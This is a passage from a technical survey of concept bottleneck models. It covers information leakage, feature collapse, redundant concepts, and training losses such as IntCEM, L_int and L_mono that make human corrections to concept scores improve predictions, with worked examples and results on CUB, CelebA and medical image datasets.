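I(ĉ; y) ≤ I(c; y),

and no label predictor can do better with the scores than the best one could do with the true concepts. On MPI3D that limit was apparently about 25%, since the hard model and the strongly penalised model both ended up there. No improvement to the penalty could have saved the other 75 points.

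The gains that Galliamov and colleagues report do not contradict this. They used all 112 class-level CUB concepts, which in principle allow perfect accuracy. Their models were far below that limit, so a penalty that made the predictions more reliable could raise accuracy without any leak. The news classifier lost so little accuracy probably because 195 concepts are plenty for telling four categories apart. Even with an incomplete set of concepts, a weak penalty can leave accuracy almost unchanged. On CUB, the minimal model with the lowest β was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

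Where accuracy does fall, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the drop should not count against the method, because it shows how much the ordinary model relied on information outside its concepts. This is convincing if the purpose is to explain or audit a decision. A doctor who needs the most accurate diagnosis may reasonably disagree, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage for such cases. Either way, the designer can use the drop as a sign that the concept set needs additions.

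If nobody can name the missing concepts, the model can carry the information on an explicit residual path, such as the unlabelled concepts in the hard model of Havasi and colleagues. A small network estimates these extra concepts from the named ones, so a user can switch the path off and get an answer based on the named concepts alone. The minimal model could similarly have one unpenalised component for whatever the concepts miss. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such a path as a place where leakage can occur, because its contents are also unnamed. But it keeps the unnamed information out of the score for "red wing", so a person who corrects that score no longer accidentally erases other information.

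## Why do concepts collapse or duplicate one another, and can a loss prevent it?

Leakage adds information to a concept score that the score shouldn't carry. Training can also leave the scores with too little variety, so that a model with 112 named concepts behaves as if it had far fewer. This can happen through collapse, where the model's features or concept scores end up varying along only a few directions, or through redundancy, where several concepts carry mostly the same information.

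### Two faults with one name

The concept encoder g first turns an image into numbers, called features, and then computes the concept scores from them. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a study of networks that learn from unlabelled images, distinguishes complete collapse, in which every image gets the same features, from dimensional collapse, in which the features still differ but only within a space of fewer dimensions. The usual measure of collapse is rank, the number of independent directions in a table of features.

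Suppose a network describes each of three parts of a photograph by two numbers, giving (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The second number is always twice the first, so the matrix with these pairs as rows has rank 1. If the last pair were (3, 1), the rank would be 2. Real features rarely line up exactly. With (3, 6.01) as the last pair, the rank is also 2, even though the pairs lie almost entirely along one direction. A practical count of directions therefore has to ignore those with almost no variation.

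Low-rank features limit how many concept logits can vary independently. Many models compute each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. In such a model with 112 concepts, if the features have rank 20, at least 92 of the logits are fixed combinations of the other 20. This is harmful when the true concepts vary separately and the features have too few dimensions to represent the differences. Some concepts can share a direction without harm, as "longer than 10 cm" and "longer than 20 cm" do when they apply different thresholds to it.

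Collapse can also mean that a concept output stays constant or never becomes active. A model that gives every photograph a crest score of 0.05 has this fault even if its features are varied, because g may not use the features that show a crest. The fault is easy to detect, since a constant score has no spread across test photographs and an area under the ROC curve of 0.5. The usual cause is that the concept is rare, which a loss that keeps the features varied does not address. The usual remedy is the extra weight on rare labels described earlier. For the crest, a weight of 19 raises the average loss of the best constant score from 0.20 to 1.32 nats, so learning to recognise crests lowers the loss much more than it would without the weight.

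### A codebook for image features

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Rank Traps*, found dimensional collapse in concept bottleneck models that match concepts to small patches of an image. Such models should suit medical images, where the signs of a disease may be tiny and scattered. According to an online summary of the paper by Papernotes (2026), the rank of the table of patch features fell from 196, the highest possible value for 196 patches, to 70 within the first few passes through the training data. The features of many patches had become similar, which makes it harder for the model to tell which ones show a given concept.

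The team's remedy borrows from vector quantisation, a method that replaces each feature vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. The list is called a codebook and its entries codewords. Here it has as many codewords as there are concepts. For each patch with features z, the training program finds the nearest codeword e and computes

‖sg(z) − e‖² + γ‖z − sg(e)‖²,

where sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed, and γ is a weight. Both terms measure the same squared distance, but the first moves the codeword towards the patch and the second moves the patch towards the codeword.

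Suppose a patch has features (1, 0.2) and the codewords are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances are 0.04 and 1.64, so the program picks the first codeword and adds 0.04 + 0.04γ to the loss. A training step then moves the codeword slightly up and the patch slightly down. Ordinary vector quantisation would also replace the patch's features with (1, 0), losing the 0.2. Gao and colleagues pass on the original features and use the codebook only as a regulariser, which is why they call the method implicit vector quantisation.

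A second component, Magnet Attention, turns the patches into concept scores. Each concept has a learned query vector, and the model divides each patch's weight among the queries in proportion to exp(−squared distance). If the queries were also (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first would receive 83% of the weight of the patch above and the second 17%. The model adds up the weighted patches for each concept and compares the result with CLIP's representation of the concept's name. A concept can therefore draw on several patches, each of which can also contribute to other concepts. The full objective adds the task loss, the concept loss and the codebook term with equal weight.

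Papernotes lists results with each component removed, on photographs of skin lesions (ISIC) and of eyes with diabetic damage (IDRID).

| Components | ISIC: accuracy | IDRID: accuracy | IDRID: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet Attention only | 80.9% | 57.1% | 45.3% |
| Codebook regulariser only | 89.4% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
| Both | 90.1% | 67.4% | 73.1% |

Adding the regulariser to Magnet Attention raised balanced accuracy on IDRID by about 28 points, while adding Magnet Attention to the regulariser raised it by about 12. But the model without the regulariser is a weak baseline, since Explicd, an earlier patch-based concept model, reached 88.7% on ISIC and 63.3% on IDRID without any codebook. Part of the regulariser's apparent benefit may therefore come from fixing a problem that Magnet Attention introduces. The full method beat the best earlier concept models by 1.1 to 3.9 points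 on the seven datasets in the summary, including 1.3 on CUB. These figures all measure task accuracy, so they are weak evidence of whether the concepts themselves improved.

It is also unclear why the regulariser keeps the rank high. If all 196 patches matched one codeword exactly, the codebook term would be zero, so the term does not rule out complete collapse. With 40 concepts there would be 40 codewords, and patches that matched them exactly could have a rank of at most 40, which is lower than the collapsed model's rank of 70. The formula also does not tie any codeword to the text of a particular concept.

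Research on autoencoders that use vector quantisation to compress and rebuild images gives another reason for doubt. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs*, found that these networks' features tend to occupy only 4 to 10 dimensions. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, put the figure at 1% to 2% of full rank and recommend learning continuous features before introducing the codebook. That order may explain why the regulariser works for Gao and colleagues, whose patch features come from CLIP, which has already learned varied features. Codewords that settle among those features could keep the patches from drifting far. Starting from an untrained network would test this explanation.

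### Penalising low variety directly

A more direct approach is to penalise features that vary too little or move together, as in VICReg, a method for training image networks without labels. Its variance term penalises each feature whose standard deviation across a batch falls below a target, and its covariance term penalises each pair of correlated features.

*Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), which uses these terms in a model for robots, shows that if both are zero, every feature varies and no two are correlated, so the features have full rank on that batch. This is possible only if the batch has more examples than features. Koh and colleagues used 64 photographs per batch, so the terms could not both reach zero for 112 concept scores.

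The variance penalty also needs a large enough weight to exclude collapse. With a target standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.1, complete collapse adds about 0.1 to the loss. If every solution with varied concepts raised the other losses by 0.2 relative to collapse, the collapsed solution would still have the lowest total loss.

Making features more varied also does not necessarily make them better. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that forcing their autoencoders to use more dimensions could make them perform worse. According to Papernotes, Gao and colleagues object to general decorrelation penalties because these amplify trivial details along with useful ones. In *Deciphering Barlow Twins*, Hansen, Jahrens and Martinetz (2025) studied a related method that makes each feature agree across two distorted copies of an image while keeping different features uncorrelated. They concluded that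 reducing redundancy is not enough and that normalising the features is key.

### Why duplicate concepts matter

Redundant concepts can make a model's explanations unreliable without changing its predictions. Suppose two concepts always have the same score, and a linear label predictor f adds up their weighted scores. When both scores are 1, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all contribute 2 to the answer's score. The task loss is the same for all three, so training can arrive at any of them by chance. Setting only the first concept's score to 0 lowers the answer's score by 2 in the first model, by 1 in the second and by 0 in the third. A person would therefore conclude that the concept was decisive, moderately important or irrelevant, depending on the model, although all three make identical predictions.

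Weights of (10, −8) also add up to 2. In that model, switching off the first concept lowers the score by 10, and the second appears to count against the answer. Large opposite weights magnify any small difference between two nearly identical concept scores, which is how f could use the "fur" and "tail" code to tell cats from dogs.

A penalty on the weights of f removes some of this ambiguity. Penalising the sum of squared weights favours an even split, because that sum is 2 for (1, 1) but 4 for (2, 0). Penalising the sum of absolute weights doesn't favour either one, because that sum is 2 in both cases. An even split makes the explanation reproducible, but a person who corrects only one of the two concepts still gets only half the effect. The correction has its full effect only if the model also updates the other concept, as models that score concepts jointly do.

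### An extra label and an orthogonality loss

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, tried to make concepts more distinct with a loss on the features. They combined it with a new model, coop-CBM, which predicts the species twice. One prediction comes straight from the features that g uses for its concepts, and serves only to train those features. The other comes from the concepts through f, as usual, and is the model's answer. The total loss is

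L_Y + λL_C + aL_Y′ + bL_COL,

where L_Y′ is the loss on the extra species prediction, L_COL is the concept orthogonal loss, and a and b are weights. In the main experiments λ, a and b were all 0.01.

The concept orthogonal loss uses q, the vector of features in the last layer before the concept scores. For every pair of photographs in a batch, it takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It then forms two sums over all concepts:

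d₁ = Σ cos(qᵢ, qⱼ) over pairs with the same value of the concept

d₂ = Σ cos(qᵢ, qⱼ) over pairs with different values

L_COL = (1 − d₁) + w|d₂|.

The paper describes this as separating the representations of different concepts, but the printed formula has one vector per photograph and none per concept. It compares two photographs by their value for a single concept, so it never compares different concepts, such as "red wing" and "curved beak".

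The two parts of the loss also work against each other. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou used all 312 CUB attributes. Two birds that agree on 250 of them appear 250 times in d₁, which pulls their vectors together, and 62 times in d₂, which pushes them apart while d₂ is positive. The net pull is

250 − 62w,

which changes sign at w = 250/62, or about 4. With w = 0.05, the value the paper recommends, the pull is 247, and with w = 10 it becomes a push of 370. Such a pair is not unusual. If each attribute were present on 10% of birds, two birds chosen at random would agree on about 256 of the 312, mostly because both lack the same things. At the recommended weight, the loss therefore pulls almost every pair of birds together, which by itself would encourage collapse.

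The paper also says that training should push d₁ towards 1, which makes sense only if d₁ is an average rather than a sum. With averages and w = 1, training would sensibly pull together birds that agree on more attributes than usual and push apart those that agree on fewer. But with w = 0.05, it would still pull together any two birds that agree on more than about 58 attributes.

The results on CUB were as follows. The third column shows models trained on a random tenth of the concepts.

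| Model | Species accuracy, all concepts | Species accuracy, 10% of concepts | Concept accuracy, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 33.6% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 75.2% | 93.2% |
| Coop-CBM | 83.6% | 81.4% | 93.9% |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 84.1% | 82.4% | 97.3% |

A standard model without concepts reached 82.3% accuracy. Most of coop-CBM's lead over the joint model comes from the extra species prediction. The orthogonal loss raised classification accuracy by half a point on CUB, 0.4 points on the AwA2 animals and 0.8 on images of tumours. It improved concept prediction much more, cutting coop-CBM's concept error from 6.1% to 2.7%. It also raised the joint model's concept accuracy to 96.4%, close to that of the independent model. In Koh and colleagues' earlier experiments, however, the joint model already predicted the 112 bird concepts slightly better than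 the independent one.

One plausible reason for the gain is that the loss helps g group photographs by species, without separating the concepts. With class-level labels, two photographs of the same species agree on every concept, so the loss only pulls them together. Because the species determines the labels, this grouping can raise concept accuracy on CUB even if the scores depend on the species as a whole instead of on the beak or the wing.

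The extra species prediction raises a similar concern because it rewards features that identify the species, whether or not they show a concept. With a tenth of the concepts, coop-CBM was 81.4% accurate and the independent model 33.6%. Leakage could account for much of that difference. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou checked for leakage by rounding the trained model's scores to yes or no, which lowered accuracy only from 83.6% to 83.0%. This result is reassuring for the full set of 312 concepts, where the yes-or-no values alone can identify a species, but it does not rule out leakage with small sets.

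### Removing duplicates before training

When a language model writes the list of concepts, redundancy often starts there. If the model describes each class separately, "a tail" may be listed again for airplanes, horses and dogs. If all classes share one list, the duplicates disappear, but irrelevant concepts can then affect the prediction for a class. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) seek a compromise with PS-CBM, which removes duplicates before training and needs no new concept loss.

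GPT-4o, a language model, proposes concepts for each class from its name and a few example images. CLIP then scores each concept against each training image, and the program drops concepts that match their own class poorly. It compares the remaining concepts by the cosine similarity of their scores across the images. It keeps the concept with the most near-duplicates, deletes those duplicates, and repeats until no near-duplicates remain. Each surviving concept applies to every class described by the concepts merged into it. On CIFAR-10, for example, airplanes and birds share "two wings", while "horizontal stabilizers" belongs only to airplanes. The program then limits the number of concepts that belong to only one class, and trains g with ordinary cross-entropy on labels derived from CLIP's scores.

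The threshold for merging is a cosine between 0.9996 and 0.9999, which is less strict than it looks. CLIP's scores are all positive and fairly similar, so even unrelated concepts have a high cosine. If the scores for two concepts each average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, their cosine is 0.99 even when they are uncorrelated. Cosines of 0.9996 and 0.9999 then correspond to correlations of about 0.96 and 0.99.

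Across eleven datasets, PS-CBM averaged 78.3% accuracy with 545 concepts, while the closest competitor, DN-CBM, reached 77.3% with 8,192. Within the PS-CBM framework, partial sharing was also more accurate than separate lists or one common list. Accuracy rose sharply when each class could keep one concept of its own instead of none, and levelled off after two.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a score that rewards short lists:

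accuracy / (log_b k)^0.25,

where k is the number of concepts and b is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could tell the classes apart. For 200 bird species b is 8, because seven yes-or-no answers distinguish only 128 cases. An accuracy of 78.3% would score 59.3% with 545 concepts and 54.3% with 8,192. The score is a mild penalty on length and does not measure redundancy itself, since 545 near-duplicates would score the same as 545 distinct concepts with equal accuracy.

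Merging also causes a problem when two concepts differ in meaning but occur together. On CIFAR-10, "hooves" and "long neck" both apply to deer and horses. If their scores were similar enough for the program to merge them, the model would predict just as well on those images, but nobody could correct the score for "long neck" without also changing the one for "hooves".

### Should correlated concepts be independent?

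The same difficulty affects any loss that forces concepts apart, because many real concepts are correlated. Birds with yellow breasts often have yellow bellies, so a model can correctly predict both for the same bird.

Concept whitening, which aligns each concept with its own uncorrelated direction, shows what forced independence does to the scores. Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced it in 2020 as a replacement for a normalisation layer inside an image network. Before the alignment, the layer subtracts each feature's average, then rescales and mixes the features until they all have a variance of 1 and no correlation. Suppose "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" start as features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The version of whitening that changes them least computes

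new belly score = 1.49 × belly − 0.75 × breast,

and the same for the breast with the two swapped. A bird whose belly is average but whose breast is one standard deviation yellower than average now gets a belly score of −0.75. Its belly appears less yellow than average only because its breast is yellow.

No cleverer choice of scores avoids this. If two true concepts have a correlation of ρ, the average correlation between each concept and its own score, when the scores are uncorrelated with each other, is at most

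½[√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ)].

If two concepts have correlation ρ, two uncorrelated outputs can have an average correlation with them of at most (√(1+ρ) + √(1−ρ))/2. This limit is 1 for independent concepts, 0.89 for ρ = 0.8, and 0.71 for concepts that always occur together. Forcing the outputs to be uncorrelated therefore lowers accuracy most for the concepts that overlap most. It also doesn't guarantee purity, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that single whitened directions still revealed other concepts.

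The objection is much weaker when the loss acts on the features instead of the scores, because uncorrelated features can still produce correlated scores. For example, if u and v are uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, one concept can use u as its score and another 0.8u + 0.6v, which gives the scores a correlation of 0.8. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou defend their loss similarly. They concede that its two parts oppose each other for photographs that share only some concepts, and that several groups of features may serve the same concept. But they argue that the final layer can combine these specialised features into good concept scores, and that earlier layers can still share what they learn. In support, they report that most feature values were close to zero in models trained with the loss.

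They also tested correlated concepts by adding duplicates to the list. Duplicating every CUB concept lowered species accuracy only from 84.1% to 83.4%. This is weak evidence that the loss handles correlation, because under the printed formula, duplication turns 250 pulls and 62 pushes into 500 and 124, which doubles the strength of the loss without changing its direction. The test also had no comparison model without the loss. They leave open which concepts should be orthogonal and suggest that partial orthogonality may suit some applications better.

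A more defensible aim is to remove only the overlap that the true concepts do not have. The minimal concept bottleneck model already does this in principle by pulling each logit towards 3 or −3 according to the concept's label. Scores that reached these targets would be exactly as correlated as the labels, so yellow breasts and yellow bellies could occur together as often in the scores as in the labels. The labels still have to be right, and class-level labels exaggerate some correlations by giving every bird of a species the same values.

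## Should training rehearse human corrections?

Most concept bottleneck models receive their first corrected concept only after training has finished. Independent training and Park's latent class model train the label predictor f on true concepts, but the other losses described so far do not reward better predictions after a correction. Koh and colleagues found that one joint model made slightly worse predictions when given the true concepts. One remedy is to correct some concepts during training, when their true values are already available, and penalise the model if its prediction is still wrong.

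### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, combined this idea with a new way of representing concepts. Their model computes two vectors for each concept from the image: vⱼ⁺, for use when the concept is present, and vⱼ⁻, for use when it is absent. A small scoring layer, shared by all the concepts, turns each pair into a probability ĉⱼ. The model then passes f a mixture of the two vectors:

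vⱼ = ĉⱼ vⱼ⁺ + (1 − ĉⱼ) vⱼ⁻.

On CUB, each vector has 16 numbers, so with 112 concepts a linear f takes 112 × 16 = 1,792 inputs. Training minimises the usual joint loss, with the concept loss applied to the probabilities.

To correct a concept, a person sets its score ĉⱼ to 0 or 1. Suppose the two vectors for "red wing" are (2, 1) when it is present and (0, −1) when it is absent, and the model gives the concept a score of 0.1. The label predictor then receives their weighted average, (0.2, −0.8). If a birdwatcher confirms that the wing is red, it receives (2, 1). In an ordinary model, the correction would replace the score with the same number for every red-winged bird, but here the vector (2, 1) is computed from this photograph, and another red-winged bird might get (2, 3). The correction therefore keeps any other information about the bird in the vector.

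*Concept Embedding Models* reports that vectors from a model trained on a quarter of the CUB concepts could be used to predict the other 84 concepts with 94.3% accuracy. Within the vectors for a single concept, birds of the same species also tended to lie close together. The paper presents these results as signs of a meaningful representation, but other researchers call such information about other concepts and the species leakage.

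A procedure called RandInt simulates human corrections at random during training. For each concept in each photograph, it has a 0.25 probability of replacing the score ĉⱼ with the true value. When the replacement value is 1, the mixture contains only vⱼ⁺, so the task loss trains that vector but not vⱼ⁻ or the score. The concept loss still trains both vectors.

On CUB, the concept embedding model identified 77.1% of the birds, compared with 73.0% for a soft joint model and 73.4% for a network without concepts. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, eight facial attributes defined 256 classes, but the models had labels for only six of the attributes. The concept embedding model reached 30.6% and the soft joint model 25.1%. A hybrid model, which adds unlabelled units to ordinary concept scores, reached 30.2%, but corrections hardly changed its answers. The concept embedding model improved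 steadily as its concepts were corrected, and it improved more when trained with RandInt. On CUB, where the concept set is complete, an independently trained model improved even more with accurate corrections, although wrong ones reduced its accuracy sooner.

RandInt did much less for ordinary models, helping slightly on CUB and making corrections less useful on CelebA. Replacing a score with a fixed number in these models blocks the gradient from the task loss to the concept encoder g. When the concept set is incomplete, the replacement also removes leaked information at random, which can make f rely less on any one concept.

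### Learning which concept to correct

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, raised two objections to random corrections. A wrong answer costs the same after twenty corrections as after one, so the model has no particular reason to improve as it gets more help. Random selection also treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected, whereas a sensible person would start with the most useful ones. Their intervention-aware model, IntCEM, keeps the two vectors per concept and adds a policy network that chooses what to correct next. For each photograph, a training step works as follows:

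1. The program corrects each group of related concepts, such as the wing colours, with a probability of 0.25.
2. It draws a number T, between 1 and a maximum that rises from 2 to 6 during training.
3. It makes T further corrections. Each time, the policy network takes the current vectors and the list of concepts already corrected, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice. The program draws one and corrects it.
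4. It computes the loss and updates the encoder, the label predictor and the policy network together.

The loss has three parts:

L_pred + λ L_C + λ_roll L_roll.

L_C is the usual concept loss. L_pred combines the task loss after step 1, L_start, with the task loss after step 3, L_end:

L_pred = (L_start + γ^T L_end) / (1 + γ^T).

With γ = 1.1, the later answer has 52% of the weight after one further correction and 64% after six. The loss therefore penalizes an error more heavily if it remains after many corrections.

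L_roll trains the policy network to imitate an expert with access to the correct class. Before each correction, the program tries every available choice and finds the one that would give the correct class the highest probability. L_roll is the cross-entropy between that choice and the policy's probabilities, averaged over the T corrections. Because the program uses a differentiable approximation of the random draw, L_pred also helps train the policy.

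The table shows species accuracy on a version of CUB with 22 concepts in seven groups. In every column except the last, the program randomly chose which groups to correct.

| Groups corrected | Independent model | Concept embedding model | IntCEM | IntCEM, policy chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 75.5% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| A quarter | 48.2% | 77.8% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Half | 54.4% | 82.3% | 85.9% | 90.7% |
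| All | 69.5% | 91.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

The independent model reached only 69.5% accuracy when given the true value of every concept, so IntCEM must get much of its accuracy from information in the image that the 22 concepts lack. The class-level labels probably exaggerate the benefit of corrections, because each correction also gives the model a clue to the species.

The policy network added little on the CUB bird dataset. Training IntCEM with random choices instead lowered accuracy under random corrections by about half a percentage point at most, so most of the training benefit on CUB seems to come from penalising wrong answers after a correction. The policy mattered much more on CelebA, where accuracy after all six corrections fell from 70.0% to 53.4% without it. A simple rule did about as well as the policy at deciding what to ask a person. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first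 gave 82.2% accuracy on the 22-concept version of CUB after a quarter of the groups, compared with 81.7% for the learned policy, and beat the policy by three points on CelebA.

Training IntCEM took about 60% longer per pass through the CUB data than training a concept embedding model. Raising λ_roll from 0.1 to 5 also made the concepts less accurate, lowering the area under the ROC curve from 0.934 to 0.896 with all 112 concepts. Just a handful of wrong corrections did serious damage, because every correction in training had been true. On four of the five tasks, IntCEM's vectors leaked more information between concepts than the concept embedding model's did.

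The loss also transferred poorly to models with one number per concept. It brought no improvement when that number was a probability. It helped models that use logits only after many corrections, and their results varied widely between training runs. The team gives the same reason as for RandInt, that overwriting a single number blocks the gradient.

### The argument for benign leakage

IntCEM leaked heavily but still responded well to corrections, which is evidence against the view that leakage always makes corrections unreliable. Espinosa Zarlenga used this observation to defend leakage in general.

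The argument assumes that concept sets are usually incomplete, so that I(y; x | c) is well above zero. Asking a language model to write the concept list doesn't solve this. Concept bottleneck models built from these lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that the lists leave something out. The approach also requires concepts that people can put into words and that an existing model can recognise.

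The next premise is that users will not accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user surveys to support it. The premise is a judgement about what people want, and an auditor could reject it.

If both premises hold, f needs task information that the true concepts do not contain. Since a residual path also counts as leakage here, an accurate model has to leak. The remaining premise is that such leakage need not cause harm. It is harmless if it meets two conditions, which use the following notation. The representation of each concept is divided into c̄ⱼ, the part that a correction changes, and a remainder rⱼ. All the remainders together are r, and the subscript −j means every concept except j.

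Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localisation: I(y; c̄ⱼ | rⱼ, ĉ₋ⱼ) ≈ I(y; cⱼ | c₋ⱼ)

Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain all the information in the image about the answer that the true concepts don't provide. Localisation requires that, given the rest, the correctable part of a concept adds as much information about the answer as the true concept does.

In the earlier example of two species that both have red wings, suppose the model stores the species in a separate unit and gives every bird the same "red wing" score. The remainder then contains the one bit of information about the species. The score, like the true concept, adds nothing, so both conditions hold. If the model instead encodes the species in its "red wing" logits, the remainder is empty and the score contains the bit, so both conditions fail.

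### A loss for the fully corrected model

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss under full correction, with a weight λ_int:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | c)), y).

g(x | c) is the encoder's output after the program has set every concept to its true value. In an ordinary model this output is c, so L_int equals the loss that f minimises under independent training. In a model with a residual path, the output also keeps the residual, so f learns to combine it with the true concepts. Computing L_int requires one more pass through f, which lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by about 10%.

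A short proof links L_int to sufficiency. If f is flexible enough and L_Y is a cross-entropy, the lowest possible value of L_int is the uncertainty that remains once the true concepts and the remainders are known:

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c).

Training cannot change H(y | c), which depends only on the data. It can lower the loss only by raising I(y; r | c), which cannot exceed I(y; x | c). In the two-species example, H(y | c) is 1 bit, and L_int reaches zero when the remainder encodes the species. The proof assumes that a correction changes only the concept part of the representation.

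There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn the simplest solution available. During training, the program writes each concept's true value into a fixed place, and it is simpler for f to read the value there than for g to encode it again elsewhere. In support, he trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values when computing L_int. Those units learned to predict their concepts with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81, and correcting them improved the network's answers.

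The main test used CUB with 22 concepts. It compared an independently trained model with a hybrid model that had 500 unlabelled units and a λ_int of 5.

| | Hybrid with L_int | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Area under the ROC curve, concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Top-five weights shared with an independent model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in f for each species and counted how many appeared on an independent model's list. Two independent models with different random starts shared 4.45 units on average, while the hybrid model without L_int shared only 2.01 with an independent model. Corrections also improved the hybrid's accuracy, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected.

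This is good evidence that a leaky model can predict its concepts well and respond to corrections. The comparison of weights is less conclusive, because a unit's influence depends on its values as well as its weight, and 500 units with small weights can add up to a large effect. They must have had a large effect here, since the hybrid was 26 points more accurate with nearly the same concept predictions. The two models may use "red wing" in similar ways, but a person who sees only the 22 concepts often won't be able to tell why the hybrid chose a species.

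Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. The second claim is questionable, because anyone can recompute the independent model's answer from its concept scores and weights. Those fully explain the prediction, even though the model's concepts often lead it to the wrong species.

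Training with L_int also can't preserve information that a correction overwrites. On AwA2 with only nine of its 85 animal concepts, ordinary joint models trained with L_int started out more accurate than independent ones but lost accuracy as their concepts were corrected. Models that kept the extra information in separate units or in vectors did not lose accuracy this way.

### When a partial correction does harm

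In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, published a reply. They define harm as the average task loss after a person corrects a set of concepts, minus the loss before any correction. Their theorem states that even if a model satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, a true correction can still cause any amount of harm.

The proof uses an example in which the answer is c + 10u, where c is a labelled concept, u is a missing one, and each is 0 or 1. The model predicts c wrongly 1% of the time. Its residual path stores whether u differs from the predicted concept, and f combines the two to compute u. If c and u are both 1 but the model predicts 0 for c, the residual path stores "different", so f computes u as 1 and outputs 10 instead of 11, a squared error of 1. If a person then corrects c to 1, the residual path still stores "different",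 so f computes u as 0 and outputs 1, a squared error of 100. Over all cases, correcting c raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, although the model is only 0.08 bits short of exact sufficiency.

The theorem shows that the two conditions do not guarantee good corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representation alone can ensure them, because their quality also depends on f. The example gives no reason to reject L_int as a loss. It has only one labelled concept, so correcting that concept is a full correction, and L_int would penalise the result heavily. A residual path that stored u directly would bring L_int to zero.

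L_int can miss harm once there are two concepts. Suppose the answer is c₁ + c₂, and f adds the concepts it receives. The true concept values are (1, 0), and the model predicts (0, 1).

| Concepts corrected | Values f receives | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| c₁ only | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| c₂ only | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The two mistakes cancel, so the model starts with the right answer. Correcting either concept alone makes the answer wrong, and correcting both makes it right again. L_int depends only on the last row, so it is zero. But few people will check every concept in a model with 50 or 100, so most corrections will be partial.

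Verghese and colleagues therefore penalise each step that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)).

Here ℓ(S) is the task loss on one photograph after correcting the concepts in the set S, and i is one more concept to correct. In the example, correcting c₁ first gives a penalty of 1. Correcting c₂ next lowers the error, so that step adds no penalty, but it doesn't cancel the earlier one. L_mono averages 0.5 over the two steps. If L_mono were zero for every possible step, no series of true corrections could raise the loss.

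With 50 concepts there are far too many possible steps to compute, so training samples five per batch. For each, the program draws the number of concepts already corrected, then picks those concepts and the next one at random. It also blocks the gradient from L_mono to the predicted concepts, so that g cannot reduce the penalty by distorting them. Only the residual path and f can adapt. The full objective is

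L_Y + λ L_C + λ_int L_int + λ_mono L_mono.

In the example with two concepts, f already computes the right sum, so it could lower the penalty only by relying less on the concepts and more on the residual path. A model that ignored its concepts entirely would have an L_mono of zero, and L_int would not prevent this if the residual path contained the whole answer. A low L_mono is therefore reassuring only if corrections also improve the model's answers.

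### How much harm the new loss removes

Verghese and colleagues first tested hybrid models on artificial data with five labelled concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones. With so few labelled concepts, they could check all 120 orders in which a person might correct them. Without L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders were harmful. Adding L_int made full correction beneficial on average, but partial corrections could still do harm. Adding L_mono as well reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone was less effective than L_int at preventing harm from full correction, so the two losses complement each other. At moderate weights, the losses changed task accuracy by no more than 0.043 percentage points.

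For the CUB bird dataset, the team drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the original image-level annotations and trained three hybrid models on each. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the task loss by an average of 0.0198 nats without the new losses, but lowered it by 0.0019 nats with L_int. Even with L_int, the loss rose above its starting value at some point in 91.2% of the 512 sampled correction orders. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4% and the largest harm from partial correction from 0.0054 to 0.0004 nats. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three models. The squared error of the concept predictions rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with L_int, but was 0.146 with both losses. Full and partial correction both did more harm when the concept set was less complete.

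These amounts are small. A rise of 0.0054 nats corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value, for example from 0.800 to 0.796, although averages can hide larger harm to individual photographs. The figure of 91.2% is a poor guide to how serious the harm was, because the team counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point. The benefits were tiny too. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts improved the loss by only 0.0019 nats, whereas full correction raised IntCEM's accuracy by 22 points. One likely reason for the small benefits is that Verghese and colleagues used noisy image-level labels, which contain much less information about the species than class-level ones. Their models may also have relied mostly on the residual path.

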